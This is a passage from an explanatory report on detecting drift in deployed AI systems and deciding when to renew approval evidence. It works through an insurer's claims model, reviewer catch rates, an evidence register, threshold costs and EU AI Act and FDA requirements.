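All these calculations treat a higher error rate on complex claims as concept drift, but it can have other causes, such as a change in the mix of claims within the group. Suppose that half of the complex claims were burst pipes, with an error rate of 10%, and half were fires, with an error rate of 30%. If fires now make up three quarters of the group, its error rate rises from 20% to 25% without any concept drift. Using finer groups reduces this problem but leaves fewer labelled claims in each.

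*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for groups in which a model's performance has fallen by more than a chosen amount. The method divides each group's decline into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to changed outcomes, then looks for a few variables that could explain each part.

The researchers applied the method to a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. When the model moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average but by 15.4% in a group containing 41.8% of patients. The method identified the number of emergency visits as an explanation for both parts of the decline. The researchers then found that the two hospitals extracted this variable differently. After they corrected it, changed inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any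 group. A change in a variable's definition can look like concept drift because the same value no longer describes the same kind of patient.

A missing variable can also mislead, as education did in the census example. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* describes a similar pattern, called confounder drift, in which the associations in the data change while the causal effects stay the same. This is still concept drift for the deployed model because P(Y|X) has changed, but the insurer may be able to fix it by adding a field to the claim form.

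A possible next step is the method in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025), which looks for the few features whose relationship with the outcome has changed. The insurer needs to check the results against what it knows about its claims. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns that widely used methods can attribute a difference in outcomes to the wrong features.

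### When reviewers' decisions become the labels

An insurer that lacks labels may be tempted to use its reviewers' decisions instead. If it counts every recommendation that a reviewer accepts as correct, then

measured accuracy = 1 − intervention rate.

In the second history from the oversight example, the model stayed the same but the reviewers got worse. For 10,000 claims, the figures are:

| | At approval | After the reviewers got worse |
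|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers accept | 200 | 650 |
| Correct recommendations that reviewers override | 180 | 162 |
| All interventions | 980 | 512 |
| Measured accuracy of the model | 90.2% | 94.9% |
| True accuracy of the model | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 3.8% | 8.1% |

The model appears to improve by almost 5 points while the share of wrong decisions more than doubles. If the reviewers approved everything, measured accuracy would reach 100%. When the model was approved, its measured accuracy was close to its true accuracy only because the 200 errors that reviewers missed nearly offset the 180 correct recommendations that they overrode. An insurer that validated the measure then would have had no reason to distrust it.

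The same labels would also hide concept drift. If the model and the reviewers both miss a new kind of fraud, the records will show those claims as correctly paid. Retraining on these records would teach the model to repeat mistakes that the reviewers accepted.

The remedy is to have people outside the review team label a random sample of all claims, including accepted ones, without seeing the model's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. They need to work blind because a recommendation can sway even specialists, as the mammogram experiment showed. Suppose they label 500 claims and find that the model was wrong on 50. The 95% interval for its error rate is about 7% to 13%, which excludes the 5.1% implied by the reviewers' decisions. If reviewers corrected 18 of those 50 errors, their estimated catch rate is 36%, with an interval of about 23% to 51%, far below the 80% assumed at approval.

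The sample has to match the current mix of claims. If the mix has moved to 60% simple and 40% complex claims but the insurer still samples 80% simple and 20% complex, it will report an error rate of 11% instead of 14.5%. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) warns about outdated samples of this kind in hospitals, and about labels that software extracts from doctors' notes. It cites evidence that notes on obese patients are more negative in tone. If a hospital saw more such patients, its labels could become less accurate and hide a decline in the model's performance.

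### Studies in which inputs and performance diverged

Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020, using a model that detects 14 conditions. They compared successive periods by applying a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test to a compressed version of each image combined with the model's outputs. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of its first wave, both after a delay. The model's average AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients with a condition above those without it, stayed roughly level.

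This is good evidence that inputs can change visibly without lowering an overall score, but not that the model coped well with the pandemic. COVID-19 was not among the 14 conditions, and software generated the labels from the radiologists' reports. An average can also hide changes in its parts. When the researchers artificially changed the share of patients from each hospital site, the overall scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual conditions moved more.

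Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, created changes that could not affect performance. A neural network's last layer ignores some directions in the internal representation it receives, so they shifted the representations of chest X-rays in only those directions. The outputs of two public models stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. A monitor on the internal representation still raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor on the outputs raised none.

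The researchers also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The best predictor of the damage depended on how the researchers defined damage. The shift in the average probability best predicted the error in the models' probabilities, with less than half the prediction error of a baseline that always assumed average damage. The same signal did worse than the baseline at predicting the loss in ranking ability, which the representation monitor predicted best.

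The two models performed poorly even on unaltered images and missed a quality standard the researchers had set in advance. Two better models gave the same result for the harmless changes. Blurred and rotated images are also a crude substitute for a new scanner or a different group of patients, so the ranking of signals may not hold in a working hospital.

### Whether performance drift is a separate kind

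Performance drift arguably doesn't belong in a list with the other three because it is their effect. Research on decomposition supports this view, since it uses changes in the data to explain changes in performance. An insurer that attributes a higher error rate to "performance drift" hasn't identified the cause.

The objection is right about causes, but the outdated copy of the model raised the error rate without any of the other three kinds of drift. A list of causes would have to replace performance drift with changes to the system. But the insurer can't observe causes directly. It can observe inputs, labels, results and reviews, and if it didn't track results, it would miss faults that leave the other indicators unchanged.

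The other three kinds of drift are not purely causes either. In the wet winter, data drift left the reviewers short of time, which could lower their catch rate. When the dishonest garage sent more claims, a change in an unrecorded input appeared as concept drift. It is therefore better to treat all four kinds as indicators, each with its own evidence, and to look for the cause separately.

### Whether only harmful shifts deserve an alarm

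Others agree with Podkopaev and Ramdas that only harmful shifts should trigger an alarm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* adds that monitors must detect a harmful shift even if it is statistically subtle. Singh and colleagues ignore declines below a chosen size, because frequent alarms about trivial changes lead people to disregard all alarms. These are good reasons not to alert an engineer whenever customers start using a new app.

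But two large changes can cancel out in the total. Suppose the share of complex claims falls from 20% to 10%, while the error rate on them rises from 20% to 32.5%. The total is 6.75% + 3.25% = 10%, the same as at approval, so an alarm based on total harm would not go off. Customers with complex claims already get worse decisions, and if the old mix returns, the total will rise to 12.5%. A test on the inputs would have prompted the insurer to compare error rates by claim type.

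Harm also depends on the chosen measure, as the X-ray experiments showed, and the insurer may not be able to calculate it for months. The insurer can reasonably use harm to set the urgency of its response, but it should still record changes that seem harmless and tell whoever draws the audit sample. Badea and colleagues similarly recommend that hospital staff check the scanners and data sources if the images have changed but the model's outputs haven't. They recommend withdrawing or recalibrating the model only when its outputs, later labels or a rule agreed in advance support doing so.

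## Using drift to trigger new evidence

After a drift alarm, the insurer knows that something has changed since the reference period, but not whether it may keep using the system. To decide, it has to work out which parts of its approval evidence depended on the changed condition and gather new evidence for those parts, a process called re-evidencing. Repeating the whole approval process would also work, but would take far more effort.

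### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose the insurer approved its system on three statements, each with a limit and a measured value:

- The model errs on at most 12% of claims (measured: 10%).
- Reviewers catch at least 70% of the model's errors (measured: 80%).
- After review, at most 5.5% of decisions are wrong (measured: 3.8%).

The third limit follows from the other two. If reviewers also override 2% of correct recommendations, the worst permitted case is 0.12 × 0.30 + 0.88 × 0.02, or 5.4%. Writers on AI assurance call such statements "claims", which are different from insurance claims.

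In December water damage doubles to 40% of claims, and the input monitor raises an alarm. The insurer then takes five steps:

1. Confirm the alarm. Someone checks that the data feed works and that a second batch of claims shows the same change.
2. Find the statements that relied on the old mix. All three did. The model errs more on water damage, and those claims take longer to review.
3. Limit use if waiting could do harm. The insurer might send water damage claims to adjusters who decide them without the model.
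4. Run the tests that bear on those statements, and no others.
5. Renew the approval, renew it with conditions, or withdraw it.

An easy mistake in the third step is for an insurer to cut the model's share of claims to 5% and consider the problem contained. Srivastava points out that this limits only the scale of the harm, because each customer in the 5% is as exposed as before. For serious harms, R-BED permits restricted use only if a tested safeguard outside the model stops the failure from reaching people.

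In the fourth step, as in a seeded-error test, the insurer compares the upper end of the confidence interval with a limit set in advance, here 12%. If 50 of 500 labelled claims are wrong, the estimate is 10% but the interval reaches 13%, so the insurer cannot tell whether the true error rate is within the limit. With 200 errors in 2,000 claims, the interval ends at 11.4%, below the limit, so the statement still holds. Srivastava calls the first result "unresolved" and rules out treating it as safe.

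The insurer needs new evidence after a repair. If it retrains the model on water damage claims, the new model will make new kinds of error, and the reviewers' 80% catch rate was measured on the old kinds. The insurer also needs to recheck a sample of past decisions. If a seeded-error test in December shows a low catch rate and the last good test was in September, reviewers may have approved wrong recommendations at any point between the two, so the sample should come from that period.

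### What each kind of drift puts in doubt

| Kind of drift | Evidence it weakens | Evidence that may survive | New evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | Overall error rate, calibration, the assumed review workload | Error rates for each type of claim | Labels for a random sample of current claims; a new calculation of review hours |
| Concept drift | Every accuracy result based on older labels; stored test answers; estimates made without labels | Tests of access rights and payment blocks | Freshly labelled cases, then a test of the model on them |
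| Performance drift | The statement that the system meets its limit | Results for parts of the system that the fault didn't touch | A diagnosis, then a test of the repaired system |
| Control drift | Every statement that relies on human review | The model's own accuracy | A seeded-error test at the current workload |

After data drift, the insurer can sometimes reuse old results. If it knows the error rate for each type of claim, it can recalculate the overall rate for the new mix, and it needs new labels mainly to check that the rates within each type haven't changed. It can't reuse old results this way after concept drift, because the old labels may now be wrong. Concept drift can also make the material for other tests outdated. A set of seeded errors that predates a new fraud scheme contains no examples of it, so reviewers could score 80% on the set and still miss the new fraud.

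Control drift is the easiest kind to overlook because the software has not changed. The insurer's test of the model is still valid, but the insurer's third statement, about decisions after review, is no longer supported. Any other approval that relies on the same people also loses its support. If the eight adjusters also review a second model that sets repair estimates, a low catch rate on one model is a reason to test them on the other.

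### The Evidence Validity Register

To find the affected statements quickly, the insurer needs a list, made in advance, of what each piece of evidence depends on. The most detailed proposal for such a list is Srivastava's Evidence Validity Register, published in November 2026 as part of R-BED. It has one record for each piece of evidence. For the reviewers' catch rate, the insurer's record might look like this:

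| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Reviewers catch at least 70% of the model's errors |
| Test and where to find its records | 200 seeded errors, 160 caught |
| System configuration | Versions of the model, review screen, permissions, workflow and monitors |
| Conditions during the test | 10,000 claims a month, 20% of them water damage |
| Date and owner | 1 March, head of claims quality |
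| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 74% to 85% |
| Review date and optional hard expiry | 1 June and 1 September |
| Events that invalidate it | Fewer than eight reviewers; a new review screen |
| Required response | A new test with 200 seeded errors |
| Dependencies | Workflow (critical), model (relevant), monitoring dashboard (peripheral) |
| Approval that relies on it | Use of the model on all claims |

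When something changes, its owner records which component changed and whether the change was a patch, minor or major. The effect on each record then comes from a table:

| Size of change | Critical dependency | Relevant dependency | Peripheral dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for new decisions until someone reruns the test, although it can support the existing approval up to a stated deadline. Invalid evidence supports nothing, and the statement that relied on it becomes unresolved. If the insurer installs a major new version of its model, the accuracy results become invalid because they depend critically on the model, while the catch rate needs a retest. When evidence behind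 an approval needs a retest or becomes invalid, the person who granted the approval must reconsider it. An approval also cannot outlast the hard expiry of any evidence it relies on.

Srivastava illustrates the register with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In one test, the agent tries to pay refunds above its limit, and a separate server is supposed to block them. None of the first 25 attempts got through, but the true rate could still have been as high as 13.7%. The pass mark was 10%, so the result was unresolved. After a new control was added, all 60 attempts were blocked, and the upper bound on that rate fell to 6%. A major change of model would then invalidate this evidence and require a retest of the block on access to other customers' accounts. It would not affect a fourth record, which didn't depend on the model.

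Every count in the example is made up, and Srivastava reconstructed the dependencies to reproduce a table he had already published. No organisation has tested the register, and he leaves open whether teams can keep such records up to date at an acceptable cost.

Three weaknesses are visible even without a trial. The first is that a record's list of dependencies may be incomplete. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch forces a retest, which is a sensible default. But if it lists three and omits a fourth, the register shows no effect when the fourth changes.

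Small changes can also add up. Twenty patches to a prompt may amount to a complete rewrite, but if the prompt is only a "relevant" dependency, none of them affects the record. Srivastava acknowledges that the register doesn't model this and advises organisations to set a cumulative limit. The insurer could instead compare each new configuration with the one it tested rather than the previous one, for the same reason it keeps a fixed reference window for its inputs.

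Finally, the table is designed for changes that somebody makes to a component. Srivastava lists drift among the events that should trigger a reassessment, but gives no scale for deciding whether a doubling of water damage counts as a patch or a major change. An insurer that wants to use the table for drift has to supply its own.

### How often dependency lists are incomplete

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, measured how often the first weakness occurs in 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that divides machine learning work into stages such as preparing data, training and evaluation. Developers declare what each stage depends on, and DVC reruns a stage only if its definition or a declared dependency has changed. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 saved changes from these projects and used automatic code analysis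 to find dependencies that the developers had not declared.

Reuse saved a great deal of work, since 83.4% of stage runs were unnecessary under the declared lists. But in 3.3% of changes, DVC would have reused at least one result even though the code or settings behind it had changed, and this happened at least once in 31% of projects. Evaluation stages, which produce the evidence, were the worst affected, with 4.9% of their reused results out of date, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation.

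Most of these cases were harmless. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 by hand, 36 involved a real undeclared dependency, but only 14 had plausibly altered the result. That suggests about 1.2% of all changes left a misleading result in place. They also tried to rerun 40 affected stages, but only three ran cleanly enough to compare, so the estimate rests mainly on the manual check. The output differed in one of those three.

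The assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois, publishes the pipeline it uses to value homes for property tax. In January 2024 a developer corrected one line in the script that measures how fairly the office values different properties. The script wasn't on its stage's list of dependencies, so DVC would have kept the old fairness figures. Of the 264 changes before the office fixed its lists in August 2024, 83 had this kind of problem, compared with none of the next 141.

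The replay also compared remedies:

| Rule for rerunning stages | Stage runs needed | Changes with an out-of-date result |
|---|---|---|
| Declared dependencies only | 16.6% | 3.3% |
| Declared dependencies plus all imported code, found automatically | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything after any change to a file that no stage declares | 54.7% | 0.4% |

Finding dependencies automatically gives the most benefit for the effort here. Rerunning a random 10% of reused stages, and adding each dependency this exposed, removed only 22% of the problem because developers kept creating new gaps.

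Public projects may be less careful than an insurer's own, and Mukhopadhyay and Nalla don't present them as a sample of industrial practice. Their main lesson still applies to the register, which relies on a similar handwritten list. Their automatic remedy applies only partly, because software can trace which files a program imports but can't detect that a catch rate depends on how much time reviewers have.

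### Working back from measurements

Safety engineers use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, links particular statements in the argument to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. If a self-driving car's safety case assumes that the car detects pedestrians at a certain distance, an indicator tracks how often it fails to do so. If the failure rate crosses the threshold, that part of the argument no longer holds. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, in which engineers link the argument to operational data and revise it throughout the system's life.

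The register helps the insurer work out which evidence a known change affects, while a performance indicator helps it work out from a bad measurement which statement has failed, even if nobody knows the cause. An outdated copy of the model, a new fraud scheme or a forgotten dependency would push the audited error rate past 12%. But the measurement worsens only after customers have received wrong decisions, whereas the insurer can use the register to require a retest before a new version goes live. It therefore benefits from having both. Its four drift indicators can serve as performance indicators if it links each one to the statements that depend on it.

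### Evidence that ages

Some evidence loses value even though nobody has reported a change. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, describe confidence in a decision as shrinking over time unless someone renews the evidence:

confidence at time t = starting confidence × e^(−λt),

where λ is the rate of decay. Renewal is due when confidence falls below a threshold set in advance. With a starting confidence of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.80, a decay rate of 1% a month gives 17 months, and 5% a month gives 3.4 months. Srivastava and Sah argue that organisations should set renewal dates from such estimated rates instead of calendar convention.

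The principle is reasonable, since a model for pricing fraud risk probably needs renewal sooner than one that reads serial numbers. But λ is hard to estimate. Srivastava and Sah call the formula illustrative and note that real decay is often sudden, as when a rule changes overnight. A smooth curve would then be too low before the change and too high after it. Solozobov's sufficiency score has a similar limitation, because its decay rates are also assumptions. The insurer could roughly estimate the decay rate by checking how many months its past test results stayed within their original confidence intervals.

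*Auditing a Moving Target* gives the clearest measurement of evidence going out of date. In September 2025, the study gave language models from four providers a startup pitch and asked whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name and university varied, so any difference in the results came from the founder's profile. A year later, providers had retired two of the four models, and another was no longer available through the same service.

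The fourth, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, kept the same name and received identical prompts. Its preference for founders from elite universities was 0.47 standard deviations of the invested amount in 2025 and 0.37 in 2026. A joint test of nine such effects found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test after correction for multiple comparisons, so the study provides good evidence of an overall change but does not reliably identify which preference changed. It also cannot establish whether OpenAI changed the model or only how it ran.

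The successor models differed more. With DeepSeek's old model, founders from elite universities were 7 percentage points more likely to receive funding than other founders, and those who received it got about €30,000 more than other funded founders. With its successor, the difference in the chance of funding rose to 33 points, while the difference in amounts fell to about €9,000. An auditor who relied on the old result would have looked for the preference mainly in the amounts, when it had become much larger in who received funding. The two measurements were a year apart, so the new model may not be the only cause of the change.

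The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs, across five providers. An audit of several models may therefore still show the direction of a bias after one of them is retired, but the size of the bias has to be measured on the model in use. The study recommends that organisations audit families of models, record the version behind every response and repeat the audit whenever the model changes. Providers' notice periods leave little time to repeat an audit. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice before retiring a model in the study, although both had promised six in their published policies.

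### Setting the thresholds

A lower threshold catches drift earlier but triggers more needless work. The insurer can compare thresholds by estimating the cost of late detection and of false alarms. Suppose that experienced adjusters audit 500 random claims each month, that the model normally gets 10% of claims wrong, and that drift raises this to 13% about once every two years. At 13%, the model makes 300 more errors a month, and about 54 more customers a month get wrong decisions after review. Suppose also that each false alarm costs £20,000 in tests and restrictions. The last two columns show the total expected cost per year if each wrong decision costs £500 or £1,500.

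| Alarm when the audited error rate exceeds | False alarms per year | Average months to detect the drift | Yearly cost at £500 | Yearly cost at £1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.8 | 1.3 | £34,000 | £71,000 |
| 12%, and again in a second audit | 0.06 | 1.8 | £25,000 | £74,000 |
| 13% | 0.15 | 2.0 | £30,000 | £84,000 |
| 14% | 0.02 | 4.0 | £54,000 | £160,000 |

These prices are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The more a wrong decision costs compared with a false alarm, the lower the threshold should be. A second audit is often worthwhile because it removes most false alarms and adds only about two weeks to the delay. The table leaves out the cost of the one or two extra audits the insurer would need each year. If the labels arrived six months late, the delay in every row would be six months longer. This would make drift more expensive but wouldn't change which threshold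 is cheapest.

A threshold can also determine what the system may do in the meantime. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes software that requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. While the bound stays below a target, the software makes only corrections that use few resources, such as recalibrating the model. If the bound exceeds the target, it hands cases to people and schedules retraining or a return to an older version.

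Lamaakal and colleagues tested this on three image streams with a target error rate of 20%. In 9% to 13% of time steps, their controller intervened when the error rate was already below the target. Retraining on a fixed schedule did so in 20% to 23% of time steps, and constant adaptation in 80% to 85%. On tissue images from several hospitals, the error rate never exceeded the target with the controller, but it did in 7 time steps with a version that lacked the bound.

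These figures don't fit the paper's definitions. The scheduled method retrained once every 1,200 steps, so it could not have intervened needlessly in a fifth of all steps. A baseline that only raised alarms is listed with a needless intervention rate of 4% to 6%, even though it never intervened. The ranking of the methods is plausible, since scheduled retraining happens whether or not anything is wrong, but the percentages are no basis for choosing a threshold.

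The bound itself is also too wide for the insurer. It adds a margin to the error rate in the sample, which for n labels and a 5% risk of ever being wrong is at least

√( ln(π²n² / 0.3) / 2n ).

With 500 labels, the margin is 12.6 percentage points. An insurer that measured an error rate of 10% could be sure only that the true rate was below about 23%, so with a limit of 12% it would always hand every case to people. With 64 labels, the most that the controller requests in one step, the margin is 30 points, which is more than the paper's target of 20%. Requiring proof of safety before normal operation makes sense where errors have very serious consequences, but it takes many more than 500 labels.

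### Renewal by calendar or by event

The insurer can repeat its tests either at fixed intervals (calendar-based renewal) or when an indicator crosses a threshold or somebody changes the system (event-based renewal). Fixed intervals are easy to plan and enforce, but a yearly test may come eleven months after a problem begins or repeat work when nothing has changed.

A simple calculation shows what the best interval depends on. Let c be the cost of a full re-evaluation, r the number of times a year that harmful drift begins, and h the yearly cost of leaving it undetected. With an interval of T years, drift goes unnoticed for T/2 years on average, so

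yearly cost = c/T + r·h·T/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c / (r·h)). If a re-evaluation costs £40,000, drift begins once every two years and each month of drift costs £27,000, the best interval is about 8 months. Now suppose that event triggers promptly catch four out of five cases. The calendar only has to cover the fifth, and the best interval grows to about 19 months. Good triggers therefore make calendar reviews rarer, but they don't make them unnecessary.

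Event triggers work only for events that somebody notices. Nobody announced a change to the GPT-4.1 version in the fairness study, so a rule to repeat the audit "when the model changes" would not have applied. Staff can also avoid a retest by recording a major change as a minor one. A fixed retest date protects against both problems.

Srivastava combines the two, so that evidence comes up for review on its date or when a declared dependency changes, whichever is sooner. His suggested maximum length for an approval is 90 days for the systems that need the closest monitoring, 180 days for the next of his four tiers and a year for the other two. He also separates four activities that organisations tend to merge:

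- Calendar reviews establish whether the evidence and the approval are still current.
- Continuous monitoring shows whether an indicator has crossed its threshold.
- Scheduled challenges, such as seeded-error tests, show whether the safeguards still work.
- Event-triggered reassessments establish whether particular evidence survived a particular change.

An insurer with an excellent dashboard may have done only the second. Srivastava chose the proposed intervals as defaults, and research offers little help in improving on them. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents by each paper's main concern. Only 14 dealt mainly with whether results remain valid over time, the fewest of any category, compared with 105 on agents' behaviour.

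### A trigger plan for the insurer

The plan below combines these pieces. Its thresholds are illustrative, and another organisation would need to derive its own from its costs and sample sizes. Legal duties to report or reassess may also apply.

| Trigger | Illustrative threshold | Limit on use while testing | New evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | The mix of claim types overlaps with the reference period by less than 85%, and chance is an unlikely explanation | Adjusters decide the fast-growing type of claim without the model | Labels for 500 current claims; a new calculation of review hours |
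| Concept drift | In any of ten groups of similar claims, the share that deserves investigation differs from the reference audit by more than chance explains (z above 2.81) | No immediate payments in that group | New labels for the group, then a test of a retrained model |
| Performance drift | The audited error rate exceeds 12% in two samples of 500 | Return to the last version that passed, if it still passes | A diagnosis, then 2,000 labelled claims for the repaired system |
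| Control drift | Reviewers catch fewer than 42 of 60 seeded errors, or spend less than 90% of the expected time | A second reviewer for large payments; fewer claims per person | A test with 200 seeded errors at the normal workload, and a sample of past approvals |

The control threshold would produce a false alarm in about 2% of months if reviewers still caught 80% of errors. If their catch rate had fallen to 60%, the test would detect the drop in the first month more than 90% of the time. Review times are available sooner but give a less certain warning.

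In the wet winter, the data trigger fires first. The share of water damage has gone from 20% to 40%, so the overlap with the reference period is 80%. Review times then fall to 86% of what was expected, and reviewers catch 38 of 60 seeded errors, or 63%. Two audits put the model's error rate at about 15%. The concept drift test shows no change within any group. The new mix probably made the model less accurate and also left the reviewers short of time.

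At these rates about 7% of final decisions are wrong, so all three of the insurer's statements no longer hold. The insurer stops using the model for water damage claims, but the team is still at least 167 hours a month short, because deciding a claim without the model takes at least as long as reviewing a recommendation. The insurer hires two temporary adjusters and retrains the model on more water damage claims.

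The insurer then gathers only the evidence that the changes make necessary. The retrained model gets 204 of 2,000 current claims wrong, or 10.2%, with an interval whose upper end is 11.6%. Reviewers catch 156 of 200 new seeded errors, or 78%, with a lower end of about 72%. Both results meet their limits, and together they imply that about 4% of final decisions are wrong. The insurer renews the approval for a mix of claims with up to 40% water damage, on condition that it keeps ten adjusters while the share stays that high. It doesn't need to repeat its test of the payment block, because that test didn't depend on anything that changed.

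The renewal also creates a new reference period. If each renewal accepted slightly worse results and used them as the next baseline, the system could decline for years without triggering an alarm. The insurer can update the claims it uses for comparison, but it should keep the limits of 12%, 70% and 5.5% unless someone with the authority to change them does so openly.

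## What laws and standards require

The insurer set its own limits and decided when to gather new evidence. Many organisations also have to follow laws or official guidance, which differ on what organisations should monitor and what makes an earlier approval insufficient. The table compares the European Union's AI Act, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for medical devices, the US banking regulators' guidance on models, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) voluntary framework.

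| Regime | Data drift | Concept drift | Performance drift | Control drift | What makes the earlier approval insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Representative input data | Only through its effect on results | Performance data throughout the system's life | Capable overseers, but no measure of what they catch | A "substantial modification" of the system |
| US medical devices | In the manufacturer's change plan, if it has one | In the same plan | In the same plan, plus reports of serious harm | Nothing specific | A significant change to the device that no authorised plan covers |
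| US banking guidance | Changes in clients, products and data | Changes in market conditions | Model outputs compared with real outcomes | Nothing specific | Results outside the bank's own thresholds |
| NIST framework | Tests for changed inputs | Only through its effect on results | Accuracy on newly labelled cases | Trained reviewers with clear duties | No formal trigger |

### The EU AI Act: dates and duties

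The AI Act's strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and safety-related AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but the insurer's model probably is not, because the Annex III entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not motor or water damage claims.

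The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The technical standards and national authorities were not ready for the original dates. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

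The Act divides monitoring between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. The main rule for providers, reproduced in springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024), requires them to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still complies with the Act. They can compare the results with the accuracy figure that Article 15 requires them to state in the instructions for use. The 2026 amendment dropped a planned mandatory template for monitoring. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

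The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' duties. Deployers that control the input data must keep it relevant and sufficiently representative, which addresses data drift. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

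Deployers must keep the system's logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. In consumer credit, labels take a year or more to arrive, so a lender needs to keep its logs far longer than the minimum to match old decisions to their outcomes and measure performance drift.

None of these articles mentions concept drift. Suppose a retailer installs self-service tills and now needs staff who help customers well rather than scan quickly. The same CV should then get a different ranking. Monitoring under the Act would reveal this only after the retailer had hired people and seen how they performed.

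### Substantial modification

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For Annex III uses other than biometrics, the provider does this itself. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. If another company makes the modification, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

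CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank's paper with input from members including Apple and Microsoft, applies this definition to a retailer's tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer also starts using the tool to assess existing staff for promotion and adds an analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. Other cases are less clear:

- The retailer retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance between demographic groups.
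- The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.

Under the EU AI Act, changes in a system that keeps learning after its release don't require a new assessment if the provider specified and assessed them in advance. A provider can therefore avoid some later assessments by defining the scope of the first one broadly. General-purpose assistants usually have no first assessment, so they have no official baseline for measuring changes. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

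A new assessment can reuse some earlier tests. CERRE cites the EU's general guide to product rules, which accepts existing tests for aspects that a modification does not affect. The insurer followed the same principle when it renewed its approval without retesting its payment block.

### Drift without a change to the system

Only a change to the system can be a substantial modification. A wet winter, a new kind of fraud and inattentive reviewers do not change the system, so they do not trigger a new conformity assessment, however much harm they cause.

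In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and raises alarms sooner for those rated high-risk. The first vendor then recalibrates its model on more recent patients, as it had planned in its assessment. If this moves some patients from high to low risk, the ward system will wait longer before raising an alarm for them, and its performance may fall even though nobody has changed it. This is data drift for the ward system, and neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification.

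The Act's monitoring duties still apply in such cases, and Article 20 requires a provider that finds its system no longer complies to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. But these duties depend on someone noticing the problem. The rules also discourage providers from retraining a deteriorating model, because retraining may require a new assessment that leaving the model alone would not. This incentive is stronger for systems exempt because of their age, since a significant design change would bring them under the high-risk rules for the first time.

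Modification is a practical trigger for the current rules because it has a date and an author, which drift often lacks, so an authority can establish who should have acted and when. Requiring a full assessment after every shift in the inputs would also create a lot of needless work, because many shifts are harmless.

Of the four types of drift, control drift fits the trigger least well. CERRE lists changes to human oversight arrangements among those that can alter a system's risk. If the retailer formally cut its review team from eight people to four, an authority could ask whether that was a substantial modification. But if all eight stayed and gradually stopped reading the applications, the authority would have no decision to examine.

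### Medical devices in the United States

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For AI, this could mean a submission for each important retraining. The manufacturer can instead use a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, a plan also covers how the manufacturer will validate each change and reverse an update that makes performance worse.

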